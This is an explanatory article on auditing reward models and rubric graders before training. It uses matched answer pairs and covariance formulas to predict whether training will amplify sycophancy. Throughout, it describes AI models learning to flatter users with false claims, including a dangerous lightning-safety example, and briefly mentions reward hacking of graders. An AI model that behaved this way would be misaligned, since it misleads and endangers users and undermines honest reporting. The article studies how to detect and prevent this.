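# Auditing reward models and graders for pressure on honesty, sycophancy and rule-following

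## What is a reward signal, and why audit it rather than the trained model?

A reward signal gives a language model's answers numerical scores, and training adjusts the model to raise them. Developers use reward signals to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and the assistant's habits depend partly on which answers scored highly. An auditor tests a reward signal by giving it answers that differ in a known way, such as one that flatters a user and one that corrects them, and recording which scores higher. The auditor can do this before any training has taken place.

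Suppose a user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and asks whether the tree it hit last summer is therefore a safe place to wait out a storm. The model could agree: "Good thinking! Lightning has already hit that tree, so it should be one of the safer spots." Or it could correct the user: "I wouldn't. Lightning can hit the same place many times, and a tall tree is one of the worst places to stand." The first answer is false and could get someone killed. If the reward signal scores it above the second, training on this prompt pushes the model toward the false answer.

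### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

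The first of those later stages is usually instruction tuning, in which developers show the network questions paired with good answers and it learns to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, the reward signal scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A policy might give the agreeing lightning answer a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise or lower that share, depending largely on the scores.

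InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model behind the classic recipe, used little data by later standards. According to Lambert, it took roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to build the reward signal, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Recipes in 2026 have more rounds of training, and several laboratories train a set of specialist models by reinforcement learning before merging their skills into one model, so a finished assistant may be shaped by several reward signals. Many recipes include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Loosening that penalty is one way to raise the optimization strength, which is how far training moves the policy toward high-scoring answers.

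### Where the score comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a network whose scores make those picks as probable as possible. The network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the answer. AI models can also make the comparisons. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which it calls a preference model, as using human comparisons for helpfulness and AI comparisons for harmlessness.

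The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the agreeing lightning answer scores 1.2 and the correction scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a rater picks the agreeing answer about 73% of the time. Fitting minimizes the sum, over all the raters' picks, of the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to each pick. A pick for the agreeing answer adds 0.31 to this sum and a pick for the correction adds 1.31, so each pick for the correction moves the two scores closer together. If raters chose the correction 60% of the time, the best fit would score it about 0.41 higher than the agreeing answer.

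Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A single score of 1.2 therefore doesn't show whether the reward model favors agreement, so an audit has to compare answers to the same prompt.

Scores can also come from a language model that judges answers against written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a typical set-up for health questions. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria that have whole-number weights, positive for things the answer should contain and negative for things it should not. The judge sees the prompt, the answer and one criterion and returns yes or no, and the weighted verdicts make up the score. An invented rubric for the lightning question might give 5 points for saying that lightning can strike twice, 3 for warning against trees, and minus 6 for endorsing the user's claim. If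 the verdicts are accurate, the answer that corrects the user gets 8 and the answer that agrees gets minus 6. But a rubric that gave 5 points for warmth toward the user and had no criterion for accuracy would reverse the order, even if the judge applied it perfectly. An unwanted preference can therefore come from the criteria or from how the judge interprets them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed such checklists as a more transparent alternative to rewards learned from comparisons, based on experiments in medicine and science. The approach has since spread. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, says that the developers dropped conventional reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its answering and its grading together. The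 reward signal therefore changes during training, so an audit at the start cannot show how the signal will behave later. However, Lambert reads the benchmarks as showing that judges tend to score below purpose-built reward models.

For some tasks, a program can do the scoring. Unit tests run the code a model wrote, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a short script compares a final number with the right one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that when an automatic checker gives high reward to undesirable answers, somebody specified the check wrongly. A reward model that does the same reflects a statistical pattern in the raters' choices, which it may have learned accurately. Conversational behavior is mostly scored by reward models and judges because no unit test exists for questions like the lightning one.

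Judges and automatic checkers are both called graders, and the distinction between them is not sharp. In the method of *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a rubric becomes an automatic checker if a program can verify all its criteria. Training runs also mix the two. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), on models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, combines them at a ratio of nine to one. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, for a total between 5 and 25, and on part of the data a program awards either 0 or 25. The developers credit the program with limiting reward hacking, where a policy finds answers that score well without being good. They also remove the model's reasoning before the judge sees the prediction, so that self-praise in the reasoning cannot raise the score. An audit of that run would have to give the judge the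 same stripped text and test the combined score as well as its parts.

### How scores become behavior

The simplest way to use a reward signal is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no training. A larger N means stronger optimization. If the policy agrees with the lightning claim a quarter of the time and the signal scores every agreeing answer above every correction, then with N = 8 there is about a 90% chance that at least one answer agrees, and so wins. Researchers often use best-of-N as a stand-in for reinforcement learning because it takes less compute and shows what a signal selects without changing the model.

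Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, also draws several answers per prompt but trains the model on all of them. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with positive adjusted scores become more likely and the rest less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO uses the group average instead. The runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* drew 8 answers for each of 120 prompts per batch, with no effective penalty for drifting from the starting model.

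If two agreeing answers to the lightning question score 1.2 and six correcting answers score 0.2, the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the agreeing answers about +1.73 and the corrections about −0.58. Scores of 0.21 and 0.20 would give the same result, because the division removes the scale of the reward. A gap that looks negligible can therefore have full effect on a prompt where nothing else separates the answers. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose answers score almost alike. If all eight answers score exactly the same, the prompt does not push the policy in any direction.

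### Honesty, sycophancy and rule-following

None of the traits under test can be read off an answer alone.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the answer should correct or disagree with them. To measure it, Shapira and colleagues first score how strongly an answer endorses the stance in the user's message, whether or not that stance is true. They then count the endorsement as sycophantic only on prompts where the stance is false. Without the second step, an audit would flag a reward signal that favored agreeing with a user who wrote that lightning *can* strike twice, even though that answer is accurate. Each prompt therefore needs a validity label that records whether the claim is true, false, contested or unverifiable. Shapira and colleagues' informal description of sycophancy includes echoing a user's position on contested claims, but their formal measure covers only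 false ones.

Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy more broadly, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which requires a different kind of reference. In one of their tests, a user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, sometimes adding that they wrote it or that they dislike it. A poem has no correct verdict, so the reference is the feedback the same assistant gives without the added remark.

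In the everyday sense, speakers are honest when they assert what they believe. A reward signal can't be based on the model's beliefs directly, because its only inputs are the prompt, the answer and perhaps a record of actions. An audit therefore has to check the answer against a stand-in for belief, such as an established fact or a log that shows whether the model ran the tests it claims to have run. Honesty also includes admitting uncertainty, and judging that requires a reference that includes how much anyone could know from the material given. The lightning answer that agrees with the user is both sycophantic and, judged against the facts, dishonest. An answer can also be dishonest without being sycophantic, as when an assistant invents a citation for a user who has no opinion on the matter.

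Rule-following means complying with an instruction or standing policy that applies to the case. The standard for judging it is the text of the rule. If a pharmacy has told its assistant never to state doses, giving an accurate dose is a violation, even though the same sentence may be the best answer available without that instruction.

### What a test of the trained model leaves open

Suppose a finished assistant endorses the lightning claim. It may have picked up the tendency to agree before reinforcement learning, from pretraining text or instruction-tuning examples. The reward signal may also have favored agreement directly, or favored something that tended to occur with it. For example, if raters liked warm answers, and the policy's warm answers tended to be its agreeing ones, training on warmth would raise agreement too. These causes call for different remedies, but the transcript would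 look the same in each case.

Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In Claude 2, some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and two forms increased during it, biased feedback and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling from a version of Claude 1.3, the poem mistakes became less common. The starting model, the prompts and the optimization method all differed between the two experiments, so the change in behavior doesn't by itself show what the reward model favored. Shapira and colleagues see the same problem in the wider literature, which they consider mostly observational and often unclear about whether the learned reward, the algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

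Scoring fixed answers removes most of these unknowns. It involves neither the policy nor the optimizer, and if two answers are as alike as possible except in the trait, little besides the trait can explain a difference in their scores. An audit also takes little compute compared with training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric judges use a lot of compute in training, because each step may require checking many long answers against several criteria. A step with 120 prompts and 8 answers per prompt requires scoring 960 answers, so an audit of 480 pairs takes about as much scoring as one step. Developers can also run the audit before training, while they can still change the rubric or collect new comparisons.

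The audit measures pressure on a trait, not the trait itself, and the two can differ. In the warmth case, a pair matched for warmth might show no gap in reward, yet training would still raise agreement because warmth and agreement occur together in the policy's own answers. Selection pressure in the full sense depends on those answers (formally, on the covariance between trait and reward across them). A pair can also show a gap when training would have little effect. Shapira and colleagues show that when a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, the amplifying effect nearly vanishes, since there are hardly any agreeing answers to reinforce. The lightning pair could then show a gap of a full point in favor of agreement, while the model trained on that signal might still tell people to keep away from the tree.

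## How does a preference in the reward change a model's behavior?

How far a reward shifts a trait depends on how the policy's own answers score, how often they already show the trait, and how strong the optimization is. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula that combines these three factors. They applied it to sycophancy, but it holds for any trait that someone can score in an answer, such as length or rule-breaking.

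### The best policy under a drift penalty

Take a single prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the policy gives each possible answer y with probability π_base(y), and the reward signal gives that answer the score r(y). In the version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyze, the new policy π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

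The first term is the mean reward of the new policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average over the new policy's answers of log(new probability / old probability). It is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. β is the optimization strength, and a larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the old policy.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and answers that agree get a reward of 1.0 while corrections get 0.5. With β = 1, a policy that always agreed would have a mean reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of −0.61. The unchanged base policy has a total of 0.60, with no penalty. The best total, about 0.62, comes from agreeing about 29% of the time.

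The general solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[e^{\beta r(y)}\right]$$

Each answer's old probability gets multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z, the mean weight, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

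$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest at π = π_β.

In the example with β = 1, the weights are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for agreeing answers and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 for corrections. Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1.65 ≈ 1.86, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 0.2 × 2.72 / 1.86, or about 29%. At β = 4, the weights are 54.6 and 7.39, and the share reaches about 65%.

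Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the model's behavior, because Z grows by the same factor as the weights. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. An auditor therefore can't predict much from a half-point gap without knowing how strongly the developer will optimize that reward.

### The change in a trait is a covariance

Let g(y) be the trait, with g = 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim and g = 0 if it doesn't. (A rating between 0 and 1 would also work.) The mean of g under the new policy is the weighted mean E[g e^{βr}] / Z, where the expectation runs over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the old mean E[g] gives

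$$\text{change in } g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The numerator is a covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have above-average weights. The result is exact at every optimization strength and requires only the base policy's answers and their scores, so in principle an auditor could compute it without training anything.

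For a yes/no trait the covariance splits into two factors. If p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ the mean weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ the mean weight of the rest, then

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The difference m₁ − m₀ is the exponential reward gap, and its sign determines whether agreement rises or falls. In the example, the gap is 2.72 − 1.65 = 1.07, so agreement rises by 0.16 × 1.07 / 1.86 ≈ 0.09, from 20% to 29%. The size of the corrective penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose depends on β and on the ratio of m₁ to m₀.

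The factor p(1−p) measures how much the policy's answers vary in the trait. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the policy becomes consistent. With the same rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, different starting points lead to very different changes:

| Agreement before training | After, at β = 1 | After, at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

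If a policy agrees 1% of the time, its agreement rate rises by about half a percentage point at β = 1, although the reward favors agreement just as much as in the other rows. If the policy never agrees, the formula gives no change at any β, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

### Weak optimization and the mean gap

The exponential gap depends on β, which an auditor may not know. For small β there is a simpler rule. The weight e^{βr} is then close to 1 + βr, and Z is close to 1. A constant has no covariance with anything, so the change in the trait is approximately

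$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

The selection pressure on the trait is this covariance, computed over the policy's own answers. For a yes/no trait, it equals p(1−p) times the mean reward gap, where p is the share of answers with the trait and the gap is the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. Since p(1−p) cannot be negative, the sign of the gap gives the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues measured this sign on public reward models and tested the resulting predictions with best-of-N sampling.

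In the example, the approximation is close at β = 1, where it predicts 28% and the exact answer is 29%. At β = 4 it predicts 52% and the exact answer is 65%, so it still gives the right direction but underestimates the size of the change.

Audits usually cover many prompts, and the average score gap across them can mislead. Suppose that on half the prompts agreeing answers score 0.5 higher, but the policy agrees only 1% of the time. On the other half, corrections score 0.2 higher and the policy agrees 50% of the time. The mean gap is 0.15 in favor of agreement. Yet at β = 1 agreement falls by about two percentage points overall, because the policy agrees so rarely on the first half that the higher scores add little agreement there. This is why the theorem for sets of prompts uses the average of the covariances. To forecast the effect of training, an auditor needs the scores and an estimate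 of p, the probability that the policy agrees, for each prompt.

### Rare high scores can reverse the direction

The mean gap can also have the wrong sign for predicting how anything stronger than weak optimization will change behavior. Suppose the policy again agrees 20% of the time and corrections earn 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 95% earn 0 and 5% earn 4, perhaps because the reward model gives high scores to their confident, well-organized style. The mean reward of agreeing answers is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the mean gap in the policy's own samples is −0.3. An auditor who looked only at the mean would conclude that this reward discourages agreement.

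At β = 0.1 that conclusion is correct, and agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.6%. At β = 1 agreement rises to about 36%, because the rare agreeing answers have a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6. This raises the mean weight of agreeing answers to 3.68, compared with 1.65 for corrections. The rare answers grow from 1% to about 27% of the policy's answers, while ordinary agreeing answers fall from 19% to 9%.

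As β increases from zero, agreement falls until β is about 0.25, then rises, passing its starting level at about 0.45. The paper's appendix explains why. At every value of β, a slight increase in β changes the trait in proportion to the covariance between trait and reward *under the current policy*, π_β. This covariance is negative at first and becomes positive once the rare answers are common enough. Auditors could therefore learn more by repeating the measurement on samples from a partly trained policy.

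Shapira and colleagues give the reverse case, which shows that rare answers can help honesty as well as harm it. Every agreeing answer earns 1, while a few corrections earn a large reward and the rest earn 0. If corrections earn less than 1 on average, weak optimization increases agreement, but strong optimization eventually reduces it.

They also make small audits unreliable. An auditor who scored ten agreeing answers in the first case would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the high-scoring ones.

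### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N sampling has a formula of the same kind, with ranks in place of exponential weights. For an answer y, let U(y) be the probability that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher than y. If y is one of the N draws, it wins when each of the other N − 1 scores no higher, which has probability U(y)^{N−1}. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so y's new probability is its old one times N U(y)^{N−1}. The same subtraction as before gives

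$$\text{change in } g = N\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

The proof assumes that two draws never tie for the highest score. Invented examples with only two possible rewards violate that assumption, but choosing at random among tied answers resolves the problem. When every agreeing answer earns 1.0 and every correction earns 0.5, the agreeing answers are the top fifth of the policy's ranked answers, and the formula gives them a final share of 1 − 0.8^N. That is 36% for N = 2 and 83% for N = 8.

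The size of the score gap doesn't affect the best-of-8 result. Agreement would reach 83% whether agreeing answers scored 0.5 higher or 0.001 higher, whereas under the drift penalty with β = 1, a gap of 0.001 would have almost no effect. The two methods can also move a trait in opposite directions. In the case with rare high scores, best-of-8 reduces agreement from 20% to about 8%, because most sets of eight draws contain a correction and none of the rare answers. Agreement doesn't exceed its starting level until N reaches 23. Optimization at β = 1 raised agreement to 36% on the same scores, so a low-compute trial with best-of-8 would have shown a decrease instead of the increase.

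### Direct and indirect pressure

You can't tell from a covariance why agreeing answers score well. Consider a reward signal that ignores agreement and gives one point per 100 words. If the policy's agreeing answers average 150 words and its corrections average 100, the mean gap in its own samples is 0.5 in favor of agreement. With p = 0.2, the selection pressure is 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08, the same as in the opening example. A matched pair, with both answers 120 words long, would show no gap, because this reward favors agreement only indirectly, through length.

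A regression can separate the two. Fit the reward of the policy's own answers as a baseline, plus b_A if the answer agrees, plus b_L times its length L in hundreds of words. Then

$$\text{mean gap in own samples} = b_A + b_L\,(\bar{L}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{L}_{\text{correct}})$$

Here b_A is the direct preference for agreement at equal length, which a matched pair is meant to measure. In the example, the equation is 0.5 = 0 + 1 × 0.5.

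The two parts can also cancel. A reward that added half a point for agreement and subtracted a point per 100 words would show a gap of 0.5 on matched pairs and no gap in this policy's own samples. Weak optimization would leave the policy's rate of agreement roughly unchanged. The same reward would increase agreement in a policy whose agreeing answers were no longer than its corrections.

The gap in the policy's own samples predicts how weak optimization will change that particular policy. The matched-pair gap helps to find the cause, and it should carry over better to another policy because it doesn't depend on how often agreement and length go together. If the cause is length, penalizing agreement would target the wrong trait. Indirect pressure on agreement may also fade under strong optimization. A reward for length promotes long corrections as well as long agreeing answers, so the final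 effect on agreement depends on which group contains the longest answers.

Evolutionary biologists had already worked out this mathematics for natural selection. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, a two-page communication in *Nature*, presented an equation for how selection changes the frequency of a gene. Let q be the frequency of the gene in each parent and z the parent's number of offspring. The change in the population's gene frequency is then

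$$\Delta Q = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, q)}{\bar{z}}$$

where z̄ is the mean number of offspring. Replace parents with answers, the gene with a trait, and the number of offspring with e^{βr}, and this becomes the exact theorem for the trained policy.

Price expected his equation to have uses outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ, and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. His fuller equation adds a term for cases where the quantity itself changes, as when offspring differ systematically from their parents. Reweighting answers needs no such term, because raising an answer's probability doesn't change whether it agrees.

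Price's covariance combines direct and indirect selection, just as the policy's does. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, offered a way to separate them. According to Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, field biologists before them had typically studied one trait at a time. Lande and Arnold distinguished the selection differential, which is the total change in a trait's mean caused by selection, from the selection gradient, which is the effect of that trait on survival or reproduction with the other measured traits held constant. If s is the list of differentials and P the table of variances and covariances among the traits, the list of gradients is

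$$b = P^{-1}s$$

These are the coefficients of a multiple regression, like b_A and b_L above.

One of their datasets shows how much this can matter. Arnold collected bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, and *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) reports an analysis of 94 of them, 39 alive and 55 dead. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes, by 0.06 standard deviations. But the gradient for thorax size was +0.58, so among bugs alike in the other measurements, a larger thorax favored survival. Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have long wings (correlation 0.71), and wing length had a gradient of −0.74. Wing length therefore contributed 0.71 × (−0.74) ≈ −0.53 to the thorax total, which nearly cancelled the direct benefit, and two other body measurements contributed the rest.

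Regression can separate the effects of only the traits that were measured. If warm answers tend to agree with the user and nobody scored warmth, the coefficient for agreement will include part of the effect of warmth. Biologists have the same problem, and Svensson describes a 40-year debate, still unresolved, about what such regressions show about causes. Biologists cannot build a bug with a larger thorax and the same wings, but an auditor can write two answers of about the same length and warmth, only one of which agrees with the user.

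### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A reward model's gap has to come from the comparisons it learned from, and Shapira and colleagues trace it to one statistic of the raters' choices. Call a pair mixed if one answer agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it, both drawn from the policy's own answers. For each mixed pair, take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). The mean over all mixed pairs is the mixed-pair bias statistic:

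$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agree} \succ \text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{agree} \succ \text{correct})}\right]$$

Log-odds appear because of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If that formula describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has learned it perfectly, then the log-odds for each mixed pair equal the reward of the agreeing answer minus the reward of the correction. Averaging over the pairs gives B on one side and the mean reward gap on the other, so the two are equal. (The method also works with other formulas linking scores to choices, each with its own replacement for the log-odds.)

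A positive B is a tendency to favor whatever the user believes, whichever side of an issue that is, so collecting comparisons from both sides of a debate wouldn't remove it. The answers in a pair may also differ in ways other than agreement. If raters like long answers and the agreeing ones are longer, B is positive even when the raters don't care about agreement.

Agreeing answers can have a lower mean reward than corrections even when raters usually prefer them, so checking which answer raters usually prefer isn't enough. In the lightning question, suppose 90% of the policy's agreeing answers are pleasant and vague, and raters choose these over a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% tell the user to lean against the trunk, and raters choose those only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of the mixed comparisons. But a 60% win rate has log-odds of +0.41 and a 1% win rate has log-odds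 of −4.60, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09, which means agreeing answers have the lower mean reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close agreement's win rate is to 100%, because log-odds have no lower limit and a small share of answers that raters almost always reject can outweigh all the rest.

In this exception, training on the resulting reward reduces agreement only when optimization is weak. If the policy starts at 20% agreement, the rate falls while β is below about 0.1, but rises to about 25% at β = 1. Stronger optimization nearly eliminates the answers about leaning on the trunk, while the pleasant, vague ones still outscore the corrections, so the majority preference again increases agreement.

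Real raters' preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the reward model can only approximate the raters' preferences. In this case B is +0.32, but the best-fitting scores give a mean gap of −0.07.

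The paper limits how far apart the two can drift. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities on those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\text{mean gap} \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of three percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.33. A positive gap is then certain only if B exceeds 0.33, which corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 58% of the time on every mixed pair. Smaller rater biases may or may not appear in the reward.

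### What the derivation assumes

Shapira and colleagues assume that the reward model has unlimited capacity and is fitted to unlimited comparisons, and that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the objective. Real reward models learn from a finite sample of comparisons and have errors unrelated to rater bias. PPO is meant to approximate the exact optimum, but this requires running it close to convergence with a sufficiently flexible network.

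The formula also treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answers to one question without affecting the others. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so pressure to agree about lightning might spread to questions about medicine, or pressure from other prompts might cancel it. In biology, Lande and Arnold similarly distinguished selection, which acts on the animals that exist, from the change in the next generation, which also depends on genetic variation. The covariance measures the selection, and how a network carries that pressure over to new prompts has to be tested separately.

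Some training runs don't fit the objective. The runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* had no effective drift penalty, which corresponds to an infinite β. The formula then predicts a policy that gives only the highest-scoring answers, but in practice the outcome depends on when training stops. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which acts roughly like using a different β for each prompt. When the policy grades its own answers, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, the scores r(y) change during training, but the derivation assumes they are fixed.

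The change in behavior also depends on which answers training samples. In the case with rare high scores, 1% of the policy's answers scored 4, and the exact optimum at β = 1 made them common. If a training run draws eight answers per prompt, about 92% of its groups would contain none of these answers. Training on those groups would favor corrections over agreement, and the rare answers could disappear before they were sampled often enough to be reinforced.

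## How are matched completions built and scored?

Matched pairs are hard to write because the two answers should differ only in the trait under test. (Researchers often call an answer a completion because the model produces it by continuing the prompt.) In the lightning example, the answer that agrees can be one cheerful sentence, but the correction has to include a reason, so it tends to be longer, less warm and more informative. Every method of making pairs controls some of these differences better than others.

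### Templates, instructions and rewrites

The simplest method adds fixed wording to an existing answer. To test whether five reward models penalize hedging, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Both sentences give the same answer, a reader can check the pair quickly, and a program can make thousands of pairs from existing question sets.

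But the hedged sentence is also seven words longer, so a low score could reflect a penalty for the extra words. An auditor could check this with a third version, such as "As you asked in your question above, the answer is X", which adds seven words without expressing doubt. A template also tests only one wording of a trait that a policy may express in many ways. Some traits run through a whole answer, so adding a phrase may not produce them. For example, putting "You're right" in front of the lightning correction would make the answer contradictory rather than sycophantic.

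Alternatively, a language model can be told to write one answer that agrees and another that corrects. Both answers are then complete and natural, but nothing ensures that they are alike in other respects. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to earlier work by Butcher, who added guidance such as "respond in a kind way" to the prompt. A model told to agree about lightning may also write less, sound warmer and leave out the safety advice, and the reward gap would then include the effects of all four changes.

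Rewriting keeps more of the text constant. The auditor starts from one answer and has a language model change only the trait. Reber and colleagues used short instructions of the form "make this response more positive, but change nothing else". The longer instruction in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) requires minimal edits and the same style, tone and approximate length, and it forbids fixing mistakes unless the trait makes that necessary.

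Finding a good rewriting instruction takes trial and error. When the answer to be rewritten was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead, so Reber and colleagues added a sentence forbidding this. Some answers have no sensible rewrite. In one, an assistant asked a user whether they wanted their clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square, and two rewrites for sentiment turned the options into "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

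### Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

An auditor can also keep the answer fixed and edit the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) did this with a reward model from the Skywork family, whose open models rank near the top of public benchmarks. The researchers collected prompts in which a person's race or gender should make no difference to the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions, and wrote each prompt in a Black and a white version or a female and a male version. A small language model generated 16 answers to each version, and the reward model scored every answer under both. The analysis kept only answers without demographic words.

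The same answer scored 0.24 points higher on average under the white version than under the Black version, and 0.24 points higher under the male version than under the female version. It scored higher under the white version in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%.

These averages are less informative than they look because Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt. The 0.24 could be an arbitrary constant, and GRPO would subtract it anyway.

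A shift that depends on the answer does affect training. Answers that the small model wrote for the white version scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the Black one, while answers it wrote for the Black version scored 0.153 higher under the white one. A constant shift would have raised both by the same amount. Demir and colleagues treat half of the difference, about 0.09 points, as a bonus for answers scored under the version they were written for. The same bonus for gender is about 0.15. Training on this reward would therefore push the policy to answer the two versions differently.

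The same design suits sycophancy. Suppose one user believes that lightning never strikes twice, another believes that it can, and the auditor scores two fixed answers under both prompts:

| | Answer: it never strikes twice | Answer: it can strike twice |
|---|---|---|
| User believes it never does | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| User believes it can | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Scores can be safely compared only within a row. The answer that matches the user's belief is ahead by 1.0 in the first row and by 1.6 in the second. If the effects are additive, matching the user's belief adds the average, 1.3 points. The second answer has a further 0.3-point advantage whoever is asking, which combines the effects of its truth, length and style. These effects can't distort the 1.3 because each answer agrees with the user once and disagrees once. The answers have to read naturally under both prompts, which rules out openings like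 "Good thinking!"

### Cancelling a rewriter's errors

Language models make unrequested changes when they rewrite an answer. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos, whatever trait it was supposed to change. Comparing an original answer with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of typos along with the effect of the trait. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) avoids this by rewriting twice.

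Take an answer y that corrects the user. The rewriter first makes it agree, then turns the agreeing version back into a correction. The auditor compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the score of the original. Neither rewrite contains typos, so typos can't explain the difference. If Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of y that has the trait and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it, the gap for an original without the trait is

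$$\delta = r(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$$

and for an original with the trait it is

$$\delta = r(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

The average of δ over all the originals is the estimated effect of the trait on the reward.

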